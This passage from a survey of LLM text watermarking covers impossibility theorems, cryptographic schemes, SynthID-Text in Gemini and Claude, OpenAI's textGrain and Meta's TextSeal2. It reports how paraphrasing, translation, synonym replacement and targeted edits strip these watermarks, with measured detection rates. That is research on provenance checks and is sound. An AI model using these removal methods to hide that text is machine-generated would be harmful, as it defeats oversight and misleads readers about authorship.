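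The bound usually doesn't prevent detection of watermarked text, because it depends on the distance between human writing and text marked with one particular key, which the watermark makes large. In the original green-list test, 98.4% of watermarked text was detected with almost no false positives, so the total variation distance (TV) was at least 0.98 and the bound was almost 1.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues raised a related objection, that even ordinary AI text is in principle very different from human writing because models choose words with computer-generated numbers that only look random. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* replies that no efficient detector can use this difference without the seed, the starting value that generates the numbers. A watermark key gives the provider's detector this kind of secret.

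The bound also applies to paraphrased text. The researchers compare a paraphrasing model's rewordings of a passage with people's rewordings of it. If the TV between them is 0.2 and the detector flags 1% of the human versions, it can flag at most 21% of the model's. They conclude that the detector must either miss paraphrased AI text or falsely flag some people's writing.

A person who rewords a watermarked passage can carry over part of the watermark, as the graduate students did in the 2023 test. This weakens the dilemma, because a detector that flags the reworded version correctly identifies text that started with the model. The bound rules out reliable detection only if the human rewordings have also lost the watermark.

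### More text as a remedy

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that the bound looks pessimistic because it treats the detector as having just one sample. Suppose the detector has *n* independent samples, such as posts from one social media account, and all of them come from the same source. The TV between the two possible collections approaches 1 exponentially fast as *n* grows. To reach an AUC of *A*, the detector needs a number of samples on the order of

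(1/TV²) × log(1/(1 − A)).

With the constants from the proof, raising the AUC to 0.95 takes about 92 samples if the total variation distance (TV) is 0.2 and about 370 if it is 0.1. The number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of TV, and the same law applies to a weakened green-list signal.

Experiments support the claim that more text makes detection easier. A simple classifier's AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it received two texts from the same source instead of one. Paraphrasing lowered another classifier's performance by about 15%, but its performance still improved with longer texts.

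The reply depends on having enough samples that all come from the same source. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* objects that sentences in a document are often related, so they aren't independent samples. A teacher can't ask a student to write the same assignment many times, and the person behind a bot may write some of its posts by hand. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their theorem to related samples, but the detector then needs more of them.

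The argument therefore works much better for a network of bots than for one essay. It also requires some difference between the sources to remain. Chakraborty and colleagues note that a watermark can reduce the number of samples needed by increasing TV, but that a thorough paraphrase can undo that increase. If TV falls to 0.01, the same formula gives about 37,000 samples.

### Watermarks with cryptographic guarantees

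The positive results come mostly from cryptography, where the goal is an undetectable watermark. A watermark is undetectable if no efficient program without the key can distinguish marked from unmarked output, however many samples it is given. This is a stronger guarantee than being distortion-free, which may cover only a single response. In terms of total variation distance (TV), the key makes marked text easy to separate from human text.

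*Can We Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*, a 2026 paper by Mazor, Morgan and Pass, credits the first such scheme to Christ, Gunn and Zamir. The scheme relies only on the existence of functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, a minimal assumption in cryptography. But its detector needs a sufficiently long block of unchanged text. If an editor changes 5% of the tokens at random, any given run of 100 tokens has a 0.6% chance of surviving intact. The scheme therefore works much better on long copied extracts than on lightly edited text.

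*Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) removed the need for an intact block. An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that a receiver can recover it after some symbols have changed, but the redundancy normally creates a visible pattern. In a pseudorandom code, the encoded sequence looks like coin flips to anyone without the key. The software can use this sequence to make the model's random choices without visibly changing the model's writing, and the detector can still recognise the sequence after some errors.

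"Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes" presents the first undetectable watermark that survives random substitutions and deletions in a fixed share of the text, however long the text is. Its security rests on the difficulty of the learning parity with noise problem, which involves solving large systems of equations when some of the given answers are wrong.

The original version treats text as a string of zeros and ones, which makes its guarantee hard to apply to ordinary editing. Mazor and colleagues point out that changing one word changes a whole block of bits, so the errors aren't independent. In some word encodings, a single wrong bit could alter every word in the text.

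Real editors also choose which words to change. Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes*, present a watermark that survives a constant share of substitutions, insertions and deletions, even if an adversary picks them. They argue that a constant share is the right test because replacing 5% of words with synonyms is easy, and because an honest editor also makes more changes in a longer text.

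One watermarking code handles insertions and deletions by making each symbol refer to a position in an underlying code. A missing symbol then causes an error at that position without shifting everything after it. This requires a model with a large vocabulary and many plausible words at each step, but ordinary prose often has only one or two.

### Text with few real choices

Mazor and colleagues designed a scheme for this kind of text. A secret function assigns a 0 or 1 to every token in the vocabulary, and the pseudorandom code supplies a target bit for each position. The software draws two candidate tokens from the model's normal probabilities. If their bits differ, it uses the candidate that matches the target. Otherwise, it picks one at random. Because the targets look like coin flips, each token keeps its normal probability.

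If two words are equally likely, the software draws two different words half the time, and those words have different bits half the time. The code therefore determines a quarter of such choices, which raises the match rate from 50% to 62.5%. If one word has a 99% chance, the match rate is only about 50.5%.

The watermark provably survives random substitutions at any fixed rate below half, provided that a constant share of the tokens in a long enough stretch have at least one bit of entropy each, as in a choice between two equally likely words. The editor may decide in advance how to replace each word, for example with a particular synonym, but chance must determine which occurrences change. The proof covers random deletions as well only with an extra assumption about how errors behave.

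These guarantees of detection apply to sufficiently long text, but they don't establish how long that is for a real model. Suppose 30% of the tokens are choices between two equally likely words, the rest are fixed, and an editor replaces 40% of all tokens at random. The match rate is then about 52.3%. Even a detector given every target bit would need around 8,000 tokens for an average z-score of 4. The real detector has to recognise the code without being given the sequence the software used.

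The guarantee is much smaller when an adversary chooses the edits. Mazor and colleagues use a code from *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025), whose security rests on a new and less established assumption. The share of edits that the watermark tolerates grows roughly with the fourth power of the share of tokens that have a bit of entropy. If 30% of tokens do, the fourth power is 0.8%, though constants that the theorem leaves out could change that figure considerably. The result proves that some protection is possible in low-entropy text, but not that a watermark will survive a normal revision.

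### Watermarks inside open models

All the watermarks above depend on software that the provider controls. If the provider publishes the model, a user can delete the watermarking step. In *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and colleagues put the watermark in the model's parameters. They add small random amounts, which serve as the key, to the last layer's biases. This makes each token slightly more or less likely in every context. To test a text of about 300 tokens, the detector adds up the amounts for all the distinct tokens in it.

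"Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models" proves that an adversary who removes the watermark from the model must make the model much worse. The adversary must change the model by almost √n times as much as adding the watermark did, where n is the size of the vocabulary. For 50,000 tokens, that is dozens of times as much, ignoring constants. In tests on two OPT models, the strongest attack reduced detection to 50% only when the quality score had fallen to 0 out of 100.

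The proof assumes that the adversary can only guess at the original model, and that the guess is centred on the watermarked version. Christ and colleagues cite the impossibility theorem of Zhang and colleagues as the reason for this limit, since an adversary who knows enough about good text could train a new model. The proof for text also covers only changes to the last layer's biases. Because it concerns changes to the model, it gives no guarantee if another model paraphrases the output.

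### Which editor each theorem covers

The theorems that a watermark cannot survive editing assume that the editor may change as much of the text as necessary, as long as it keeps its quality or meaning. The theorems that a watermark can survive assume limits on how much the editor changes, how the editor chooses the changes, or what the editor knows.

| Result | What the editor can do | What happens to the watermark |
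|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Make unlimited small changes, with a perfect judge and good mixing | The editor can remove it |
| Falahati and Golab | Paraphrase under idealised conditions | It can't be both robust and imperceptible |
| Christ and Gunn | Make random substitutions and deletions at a constant rate | It survives |
| Golowich and Moitra | Choose edits to a constant share of high-entropy text | It survives |
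| Mazor and colleagues | Replace just under half the tokens at random | It survives, even at low entropy |
| Christ and colleagues | Change an open model's last layer, with limited knowledge of the original | It survives unless quality falls sharply |

Mazor and colleagues use an example to show why the limit can't exceed half when each choice has two options. Suppose a model writes a long series of words, each equally likely to be "Zero" or "One". By changing up to half of them, an editor can reach about half of all possible series. If any of these is unmarked, the editor can remove the watermark. If the detector flags them all, it also flags at least half of all random series, a false positive rate too high for the detector to be useful.

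*The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (2025) proves a general limit. If a watermark's code uses *q* different symbols, no scheme can reliably survive an adversary who can change more than a fraction 1 − 1/*q* of the symbols in the encoded text. That fraction is half for two symbols and 99% for a hundred. Intuitively, replacing every symbol in the text with a random one changes this fraction on average and leaves only noise. The paper also shows that watermarks can survive any lower rate of independent errors, so the limit is exact.

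Removing a watermark takes far fewer changes if the editor targets the words that carry it instead of replacing words at random. Suppose the model had a real choice for only 20% of the words in a standard contract. If someone replaces 40% of all the words at random, about 60% of the words the model chose remain, along with some of the watermark. Someone who knows which words those were can remove the watermark completely by choosing them all again, which changes at most a fifth of the contract and leaves it just as good. The random walk of Zhang and colleagues can find those words by trial and error, because the judge rejects harmful changes to the rest.

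## SynthID-Text in Gemini and Claude

Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude both mark their text with versions of SynthID-Text, a watermark from Google DeepMind. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works and how Google tried it on Gemini's users. Like the scheme of Mazor and colleagues, SynthID-Text draws candidate tokens from the model's normal probabilities and uses the key to choose between them, but it repeats the choice over many rounds.

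### A tournament for each word

At each step, the software combines the key with the four preceding tokens to produce a seed. The seed determines a series of scores, each 0 or 1, for every token in the vocabulary. The software then draws candidates using the model's probabilities, so a likely token can be drawn more than once, and pairs them at random. In the first round, it keeps the candidate with the higher first score from each pair, breaking ties at random. It uses the second scores in the second round, and so on until one candidate is left, which becomes the next token.

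Suppose the model is continuing "The weather today was cold and", and only three words are possible.

| Word | Model's probability | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| overcast | 30% | 1 | 1 |
| windy | 20% | 0 | 1 |

A two-round tournament needs four candidates. Suppose the software draws "grey", "overcast", "grey" and "windy". In the first pair, "overcast" beats "grey" by 1 to 0. The second pair, "grey" and "windy", is tied at 0, and a random tie-break picks "grey". In the final, "overcast" beats "grey" on the second score, so the model writes "overcast".

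A different draw could have produced another winner, but with these scores "overcast" wins about 69% of the time instead of 30%. If the four preceding tokens were different, the scores would change and might favour "grey" just as strongly. Averaged over all seeds, each word keeps its original probability, so the watermark is distortion-free for a single token.

SynthID-Text preserves the model's word probabilities on average only if each match has exactly two candidates. In a single round, one word might have a 90% chance of being drawn and the only other word 10%. If the likelier word has the higher score, it loses only when both candidates are the other word, so it wins 99% of the time. If it has the lower score, it wins only when it is both candidates, which happens 81% of the time. The average is still 90%. With three candidates, the two figures become 99.9% and 72.9%, which average about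 86%, so the model would use its less likely words too often. Dathathri and colleagues offer the three-candidate version for cases where detection matters more than quality. Gemini uses the distortion-free version with two candidates.

The software also skips the watermark whenever the preceding four-token sequence has already appeared in the response. Otherwise the watermark would keep favouring the same word after that sequence, which can trap the model in a loop.

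The researchers generally used 30 rounds. A tournament of that length would need more than a billion candidates for every token if it were actually run, but the software can calculate its effect on the probabilities directly. On Gemma 7B, an open Google model, the watermark added 0.57% to the time needed to generate each token.

### What the detector averages

To check a text, the detector uses the key to recompute each token's scores, then averages them over all tokens and rounds. Unmarked text averages about 0.5, because each score is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Marked text averages higher, because every round favours the 1s. In the example, "overcast" would add two 1s to the total.

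The size of the excess depends on entropy, because two candidates can have different scores only if they are different words. With two equally likely words, one round gives an average of 0.625, but if one of them has a 99% chance, the average is only about 0.505. The scheme of Mazor and colleagues gives the same figures. Later rounds add evidence, but each adds less than the one before, because every round makes the favoured word more certain. If only one word is possible, all the candidates are identical and 30 rounds have no effect.

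Detection also depends on text length. In a simplified version with one round, where every token is a choice between two equally likely words, the average text needs 256 tokens to reach a z-score of 4. If only half the tokens offer such a choice, it needs 1,024 tokens.

Newer models tend to produce text with less entropy, as the WaterPark tests on Llama suggested. Dathathri and colleagues note that training on human ratings can reduce it further.

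The plain average can be converted into a p-value, but for their main tests the researchers used a scoring function trained on marked and unmarked text, because it detects more. *TextSeal* (2026) rejects this function for legal or regulatory uses because it gives no guarantee about false positives and its results depend on its training texts. A provider that uses it loses part of the protection that distinguishes watermarks from AI-text classifiers. Google's released detector can also return "uncertain", according to *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026). This lowers the error rate on the remaining texts but leaves some texts without a verdict.

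### The experiment on Gemini's users

When Google DeepMind (2024) announced text watermarking for Gemini in May 2024, it warned that SynthID "isn't a silver bullet". To test whether users would notice any loss of quality, Google sent a random share of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to the same model without a watermark, then compared how often users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

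The two groups together contained about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate 0.02% lower, and neither difference was statistically significant. The rates come only from the responses that users chose to rate, which were fewer than 20 million. The experiment tested user satisfaction, not how well the watermark survives editing. Nemecek and colleagues add that Google ran the experiment itself and published only the combined results, so outsiders can't check them.

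Google also ran a smaller test and published the data. Raters compared Gemma 7B's watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions. They showed no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

At first, Google marked only text from the Gemini app and website. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) reports a test that looks for a watermark by querying a model, without the key. The test clearly detected SynthID-Text on Gemma 7B but found no sign of it in Gemini 1.5 Flash accessed through Google's developer API. So during that period, text from a Gemini model could be unmarked because it came through another company's product.

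### What happens after editing

Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that editing the text, including paraphrasing it with another model, weakens the watermark, and that the watermark can be forged. They add that paraphrasing usually changes the text significantly. That is true of the wording, but in tests by Krishna and colleagues, most heavily paraphrased passages roughly kept their meaning.

Outside researchers have since tested the open-source version on open models. *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google’s SynthID* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2025) used 200 watermarked and 200 unwatermarked texts, each 200 tokens long. The table shows some of the results.

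| Edit | Marked texts flagged | Unmarked texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Synonyms, up to 30% of words | 98% | 0.5% |
| Synonyms, up to 70% of words | 82% | 3.5% |
| DIPPER, 10% setting with slight reordering | 89.5% | 23% |
| Into French and back | 67.5% | 15.5% |
| Into Chinese and back | 67.5% | 22.5% |
| Pasted into ten times as much human text | 99.5% | 53% |

The researchers chose a new threshold for each kind of edit to get the best balance of errors, so each column makes sense only alongside the other. In the last row, the detector flagged nearly all the watermarked texts but also more than half of the unmarked ones, and the AUC was only 0.62. At a false positive rate of 1%, detection rates after most of these edits would be considerably lower than those in the table. The DIPPER setting was also much lighter than the 40% and 60% settings in the green-list tests.

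The synonym results may be too favourable because a language model filled each gap with its most probable word, which could often have been the original. *ByteMark* (2026) also found that the AUC for detecting the watermark stayed above 0.95 after random deletion of 15% of the words or insertion of a similar number of random tokens, though the detection rate at a fixed threshold may be much lower.

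The results for unedited text vary even more. Nemecek and colleagues tested the distortion-free version on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 at a false positive rate of 1%. It detected 39% of 200-token passages from either model, and 56% to 59% of 400-token passages. Han and colleagues had detected all their unedited passages at the same length, probably because their small model continued web pages, where many next words are possible, while Nemecek and colleagues used models trained to follow instructions. Chatbots are more like the instruction-trained models. The two studies may also have used different settings.

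Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, found that the detector recognised only 6 of 30 unedited texts from Gemma 2. After a small model paraphrased those six texts in different ways, 58 of the 59 usable paraphrases escaped detection. The sample is too small for a precise rate. They also cite a larger WaterPark test in which moderate paraphrasing reduced detection of SynthID-Text from 99.8% to 49.8%.

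These tests don't measure Google's and Anthropic's own detectors, which may use other settings and work on models with more or less entropy.

### The Claude deployment

In August 2026, Anthropic described Claude's watermark as "a version of the SynthID-Text approach". According to Nemecek and colleagues, Anthropic has not disclosed how strongly it applies the watermark or whether it turns the watermark off when entropy is low.

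Anthropic announced that models launched in the EU on or after 2 August 2026 would carry the watermark from the start. Older models would get it over the following months, because EU law allows a transition period for them. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) correctly limited its report to new models, but headlines such as Tom's Guide's *Claude is watermarking every response* and *Claude will now watermark all content generated using its tools* (Uko, 2026) wrongly suggested that all of Claude's output had changed at once.

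Anthropic began adding watermarks to text from older models in the autumn. *Claude-Wasserzeichen nun für ältere Modelle* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Anthropic told its API customers, who use Claude in their own software, that it would watermark text from Mythos 5, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 starting on 3 November. By early December, Anthropic listed 19 models with text watermarks, including Opus 3, and said it was still working on other earlier models. Text that a model wrote before Anthropic added the watermark remains unmarked.

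Anthropic warns that the watermark may also be unreliable on six of the older models if a developer changes the temperature, top_p or top_k, settings that control how readily the model picks less likely words. A low temperature weakens any watermark of this kind because it reduces entropy, but the warning also covers raising the temperature, which would normally strengthen it. SynthID-Text itself works at any temperature above zero, so the problem probably comes from how Anthropic added the watermark to these models. Cornelißen reports that Anthropic advised customers who rely on the watermark for legal compliance to keep the default settings.

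For supported models, the watermark covers Claude's apps, its coding tool and the API, as well as access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It applies worldwide because, according to Anthropic, the company doesn't yet have a durable way to limit it by region. Users can't turn it off. Claude also attaches signed metadata to some types of file.

Some users feared that the watermark could identify them. Anthropic says that neither the watermark nor its key contains anything about a user, an organisation or a chat. Nemecek and colleagues point out that outsiders can't confirm this. The published method carries no user information, but a provider could give each customer a different key and trace a text to a customer by checking which key matches. They say that only an independent audit of Anthropic's keys could settle the question.

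Access to the detector is limited. In August, Anthropic promised to release a detection API soon. As of early December it was in private preview, open to organisations such as regulators, police forces, news media, fact-checkers, researchers and schools, and to selected companies that must check their own output. Anthropic plans to widen access, but individual writers aren't among its examples of eligible users. A school may therefore be able to test a student's essay when the student can't. Nemecek and colleagues object that someone who disputes a result would have to rely on a tool that the provider calibrates and controls.

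### The dispute over quality

Many users objected that the watermark would make Claude's output worse, especially its code, and some cancelled their subscriptions. Anthropic replied that its internal tests found no effect on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's text, and cited the Gemini experiment. Nobody outside the company can compare marked and unmarked answers from the same Claude model, so Nemecek and colleagues tested the published method instead.

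Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 each answered 500 questions three times. The first two answers used the same random seed, one with the watermark and one without. The third was unmarked and used a different seed, to show how much answers vary by chance. The watermark changed perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts a text, by 0.3% on average. An AI judge rated most pairs as ties and showed almost no preference in the rest.

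For code, the models made ten attempts at each of 364 programming problems. With Gemma, 61.8% of the watermarked programs passed their tests, compared with 61.4% of the unmarked ones. With Llama, the figures were 60.7% and 63.8%, and the researchers' confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. A distortion-free watermark is guaranteed to cause no change only on average over all keys, so the particular key used may have lowered the pass rate on these problems. If a provider kept using such a key, its users would still be affected.

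The complaint about code has a basis in earlier research. Nemecek and colleagues cite a study in which watermarking all of the code by favouring certain tokens produced fewer working programs. SynthID-Text's distortion-free version does much less harm, but its signal in code is so weak that detection was barely better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.55 on Gemma and 0.57 on Llama. Between a quarter and a third of the programs were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark. Anthropic says that in code the watermark mainly affects arbitrary choices, such as the wording of comments.

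Thumbs-up ratings and comparisons of two answers would not reveal a loss of variety between responses, which Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge for the version they used on Gemini. With the watermark, someone who asks for ten slogans in ten separate chats might get more similar suggestions than without it.

The evidence therefore supports Anthropic's claim for ordinary prose but is less settled for code, and it comes from much smaller models than Claude. Anthropic could test the claim directly by releasing pairs of answers from the same Claude model, with and without the watermark. Nemecek and colleagues say these pairs would be cheap to produce.

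### Written by Claude or processed by Claude

Anthropic says that if the detector finds Claude's watermark, the text "may have been generated or processed by Claude". Processing includes proofreading, translating and summarising text that a person wrote. Axios gives the example of a communications team that drafts a press release and uses Claude to clean it up. Holland & Hart's *Claude leaves a mark* explains that in legal work, a detected watermark doesn't establish who developed an argument or did the research.

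This happens because a model asked to correct a draft writes the whole text again, one token at a time. Where it copies the person's words, one token has nearly all the probability, so the tournament has almost no effect on the choice. The key does influence the choice when the model rewords a sentence, because several tokens are plausible there. The detector works from the finished text alone, without the draft or the user's request.

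In the simplified one-round version, with two equally likely words at each choice, a 600-token essay would have an average score of about 0.53 if 150 of its tokens carried evidence of the watermark. Three different histories could produce that score. The student may have written the essay and had Claude reword a quarter of it. Claude may have written all of it, and the student then replaced three quarters. Or Claude may have written every word, on a subject with so many fixed terms that it had a real choice only 150 times.

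A stronger signal wouldn't show whether a person or Claude came up with an essay either, because Claude's translation of a person's essay can score as high as an essay Claude invented. People who write in a second language are especially at risk of having their work mistaken for Claude's. EU law exempts AI assistance with standard editing from the marking duty, but tournament sampling works the same way whatever the user asks for.

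Light proofreading may leave no detectable trace, but Anthropic doesn't say how much rewording is enough to leave one. A writer who asks for a light polish can't easily predict whether the result will be detectable.

Anthropic also says that heavy editing, paraphrasing, translation or mixing with other writing can defeat the watermark in Claude's text. It expects some of the watermark to survive light editing. Anthropic argues that if a rewrite replaces every word, it is debatable whether the text is still AI-generated. That argument is reasonable if a person rewrote the text, but not if another model did.

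The independent tests also suggest that an editor can remove the watermark without replacing every word. Within a week of Anthropic's announcement, more than 10,000 people had bookmarked a tool on the software-sharing site GitHub that supposedly removes it, but Nemecek and colleagues found no published evidence that the tool worked. An ordinary chatbot may be enough to remove the watermark, as it usually was in the WaterPark tests.

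## OpenAI's textGrain and its published detection rates

By 2024, OpenAI had a text watermark for ChatGPT that internal documents described as 99.9% effective, but the company chose not to release it. According to BTW Media's *OpenAI’s text watermarking method for detecting AI-generated text*, OpenAI worried that bad actors could get around the watermark and that it could disproportionately affect groups such as non-native English speakers. These groups could be affected even without false alarms, because a text that ChatGPT has only corrected can carry the watermark, as with Claude.

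OpenAI changed its policy in October 2026, when it announced a watermark called textGrain in response to the EU's marking rules. The earlier watermark did poorly against translation and rewriting, and Rijo reports that textGrain's signal also mostly disappears when someone rewords or translates the text.

### Which text carries the watermark

OpenAI said it would add the watermark to text from ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, for eligible users in the EU over the following weeks. API customers worldwide can turn it on for certain models, but it is off by default. Rijo notes that OpenAI did not name those models or say what makes a user's text eligible.

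Anthropic marks Claude's text worldwide, but OpenAI said it was "not making text watermarking a global default at launch". Text from an OpenAI model may therefore be unmarked because the user was outside the EU or used another company's product that left the watermark off. A negative result from OpenAI's detector is thus even less informative than one from a detector for a watermark that applies everywhere.

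Only approved researchers and expert organisations can use the detector, and OpenAI decides on each application individually. The detector reports whether it finds an OpenAI watermark, but doesn't identify the user or reveal the conversation. OpenAI gave "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives" as its reason for not opening the detector to the public. It plans to release the technology as open source.

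### Gumbel-max sampling

textGrain adapts a method called Gumbel-max sampling, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson turned into a watermark while working at OpenAI. At each step, the software uses the key and the preceding tokens to give every candidate token a random-looking number *R* between 0 and 1. If *p* is the model's probability for a token, the software chooses the token with the largest value of

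R^(1/p).

Suppose "grey" has a probability of 70% and "overcast" 30%. If *R* is 0.5 for "grey" and 0.8 for "overcast", the formula gives 0.37 and 0.48, so the model writes "overcast". If *R* for "overcast" were 0.6 instead, the formula would give it 0.18 and the model would write "grey". A less likely word needs a higher *R* to be chosen. Across all possible keys, "grey" is chosen exactly 70% of the time, which matches its original probability and makes the watermark distortion-free.

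The detector recomputes *R* for each token in the text and adds up the scores

−ln(1 − R).

A token with an *R* of 0.5 scores 0.7, and one with an *R* of 0.99 scores 4.6. Unmarked text averages 1 per token, because its words have no connection to the key. Marked text averages more, because watermarking tends to select tokens with a high *R*.

As with other watermarks, the excess depends on entropy. *Permute-and-Flip* (2024) shows that the average excess per token is at least 0.645 times the entropy in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats). For a choice between two equally likely words, this lower bound is 0.45 and the exact excess is 0.5. With Gumbel-max, a text made up of such choices would reach an average z-score of 4 after 64 tokens, compared with 256 for the one-round version of SynthID-Text. If one of the two words had a 99% chance each time, Gumbel-max would need about 6,900 tokens to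 reach the same score.

The drawback of this strong signal is that the choice of each token is no longer random once the key and the preceding tokens are fixed. If two people ask the same model the same question, they get the same first word, which gives them the same context for the second word, and so on to the end of the answer. Ten separate chats given the same request for a slogan would produce identical slogans, whereas with SynthID-Text the slogans might only be more alike than usual.

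*GumbelSoft* (2024) was an early attempt to restore variety. It chooses tokens by a random draw that favours high values, instead of always taking the token with the highest value.

### A budget for the key

textGrain limits how much of each token's entropy the key may use up. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, describe how it works. The key sorts the vocabulary into blocks and fills a table with random-looking numbers, with one row for each block and several columns. It also selects one of the columns. The software then makes blocks with high numbers in that column more likely, within two limits:

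- Averaged over the columns, every block must keep its original probability.
- The key may remove no more than a set share of the token's entropy.

Within these limits, the software favours high numbers as strongly as it can. It then uses fresh random numbers to draw a block, then a token from that block, so the same question can get different answers. The detector looks up the number for each token's block in the selected column, converts it to a value between 0 and 1, and scores that value with the Gumbel-max formula.

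Suppose the only possible words are "grey" and "overcast", each with a 50% chance, so the choice has one bit of entropy. If the budget is half, the key can remove half a bit, which is enough to raise the chance of the word it favours from 50% to 89%. The key favours "grey" in some contexts and "overcast" in others, so each word still has a 50% chance on average.

The table shows the effect of different budgets in this simplified case. The last column gives the chance that two answers to the same question agree on ten such choices in a row.

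| Share of entropy the key may use | Chance of the favoured word | Signal compared with a full budget | Two answers agree on ten choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | None | 0.1% |
| 25% | 79% | 57% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 89% | 78% | 11% |
| 75% | 96% | 92% | 43% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first half of the budget provides most of the signal, but most of the loss in variety comes from the second half. A provider can therefore recover much of the variety by giving up about a fifth of the signal, though this leaves less signal to lose when someone edits the text.

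### OpenAI's detection rates

OpenAI's published detection rates are for a target false positive rate of 1%. For psychology text, they are 80% at 200 tokens and 95% at 400. If every passage carried an equally strong signal, doubling the length should have raised detection to about 98%. The 95% rate suggests that in some passages the model had few plausible words to choose from, so extra length helped less.

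Detection was "substantially lower" for mathematics. OpenAI also warned that good results under ideal conditions do "not guarantee reliable detection in everyday use".

In the editing test, the detector found the watermark in 92% of the 400-token passages before any changes. Replacing 10% of the words with synonyms reduced detection to 66%, and replacing 25% reduced it to 17%. Detection rates for 200-token passages would probably be lower.

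If the scores of marked and unmarked texts follow bell curves of equal width, these rates correspond to average z-scores of about 3.7, 2.7 and 1.4, against a fixed threshold of 2.3. Replacing a quarter of the words therefore removes a little over 60% of the signal, roughly what the survival formula for scattered edits predicts for a context width of two or three. The text would have to be about 3,000 tokens long, or some 2,200 words, to get back to 92% detection. It may need to be even longer, because the extra length helped much less than expected on psychology text.

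Changing a quarter of the words is a lot for a proofreader, but not for someone revising a draft to sound more like their own writing. Synonym replacement is also a fairly mild test because it doesn't change word order or sentence structure.

### Tests of a rebuilt textGrain

The best evidence on how often textGrain is detected after paraphrasing comes from *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Meta researchers who designed a rival watermark. OpenAI's code isn't public, so they built their own version of textGrain from its technical report and used a budget of half the entropy. They warn that OpenAI may use different settings.

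The researchers had Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, answer questions that ask for simple explanations, and tested the first 200 tokens of each answer at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The detector found their version of textGrain in 91% of unedited answers. This fell to 63% after 10% of the words were randomly replaced, 24% after 20% were replaced, and 5% after a small language model paraphrased the answers.

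The drop after 10% replacement is close to the one OpenAI reported, although the texts were half as long and the threshold was stricter. The 5% detection rate after paraphrasing is still 50 times the false positive rate, so some paraphrases kept part of the signal. But a detector that misses 19 out of 20 paraphrased texts has little practical use. The paraphraser was Llama-3.2-3B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary laptop.

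Sander and colleagues also tested textGrain on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. With the false positive rate again at 0.1%, they could detect their best version in 8% of answers at 512 tokens and 38% at 2,048. On short programming problems, they could detect it in 46% of answers at 256 tokens. They didn't test translation.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee approached editing mathematically. In their model, each token keeps its link to the key with probability ε and otherwise looks unmarked. They measure the model's uncertainty by Δ, the chance that it writes anything other than its most likely token. If textGrain's table has a fixed number of columns and the budget is a fixed share of the entropy, the text length needed for detection grows roughly in proportion to

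1/(ε²Δ²).

For Gumbel-max, the amount of text needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/(ε²Δ). If editing halves the share of tokens that keep their link to the key, both watermarks need four times as much text. If the model is half as uncertain, textGrain again needs four times as much, but Gumbel-max needs only twice as much. Edited text on a subject with many fixed terms, where the model is less uncertain, is therefore especially hard to detect with textGrain.

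Gumbel-max has this advantage only if its detector uses a better method than adding up the scores. With a plain sum, its limit is the same as textGrain's. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee also show that the budget doesn't cause textGrain's weakness, by constructing a simple watermark that uses the same amount of entropy but stays detectable in a case where textGrain doesn't. The weakness comes from the limited number of columns in the table. Adding columns helps up to a point but takes more computing.

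They also propose a better detector for textGrain. It counts how many tokens have unusually high scores, using several cut-offs. In long texts, its rate of missed watermarks falls faster with length than that of OpenAI's detector, which sums the scores. OpenAI could adopt it without changing the watermark, since it uses the same token scores.

The theory describes how the required length grows in heavily edited text, so it doesn't give a detection rate for a 400-token passage. In tests by Sander and colleagues with a 256-column table, editing weakened textGrain about as much as it weakened watermarks based more directly on Gumbel-max.

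### From TextSeal to TextSeal2

Meta's first watermark, TextSeal, restored variety to Gumbel-max by choosing between two keys at random for each token. The detector can't determine which key was used, so it has to average the scores from both, one of which carries no signal for that token. Averaging halves the signal but reduces the random noise only by a factor of √2, so TextSeal needs about twice as much text as a watermark whose detector can identify the right key.

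TextSeal2 merges the keys instead. The software converts each key's number for a token to a bell-curve scale, giving G₁ and G₂, and combines them into G = (G₁ + G₂)/√2. It then mixes in fresh random noise, η:

ρG + √(1 − ρ²)η.

The result, converted back to the scale from 0 to 1, replaces the token's number in the Gumbel-max formula. The same question always gets the same answer if there is no noise (ρ = 1), and there is no watermark if there is only noise (ρ = 0). A ρ of 0.81 uses about half of a typical token's entropy, so ρ has much the same role as textGrain's budget. The detector scores the merged number for every token and no longer has to guess. Mixing in noise this way comes from AutoMark, another watermark from 2026.

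Sander and colleagues prove that no distortion-free watermark can give the detector more evidence per token than the entropy its key uses up. Any gain in detection therefore reduces variety, and designs differ only in how much detection they gain for a given loss of variety. To compare watermarks fairly, the researchers set them all to the same level of variety, measured with Self-BLEU, which shows how much wording the answers to the same question share.

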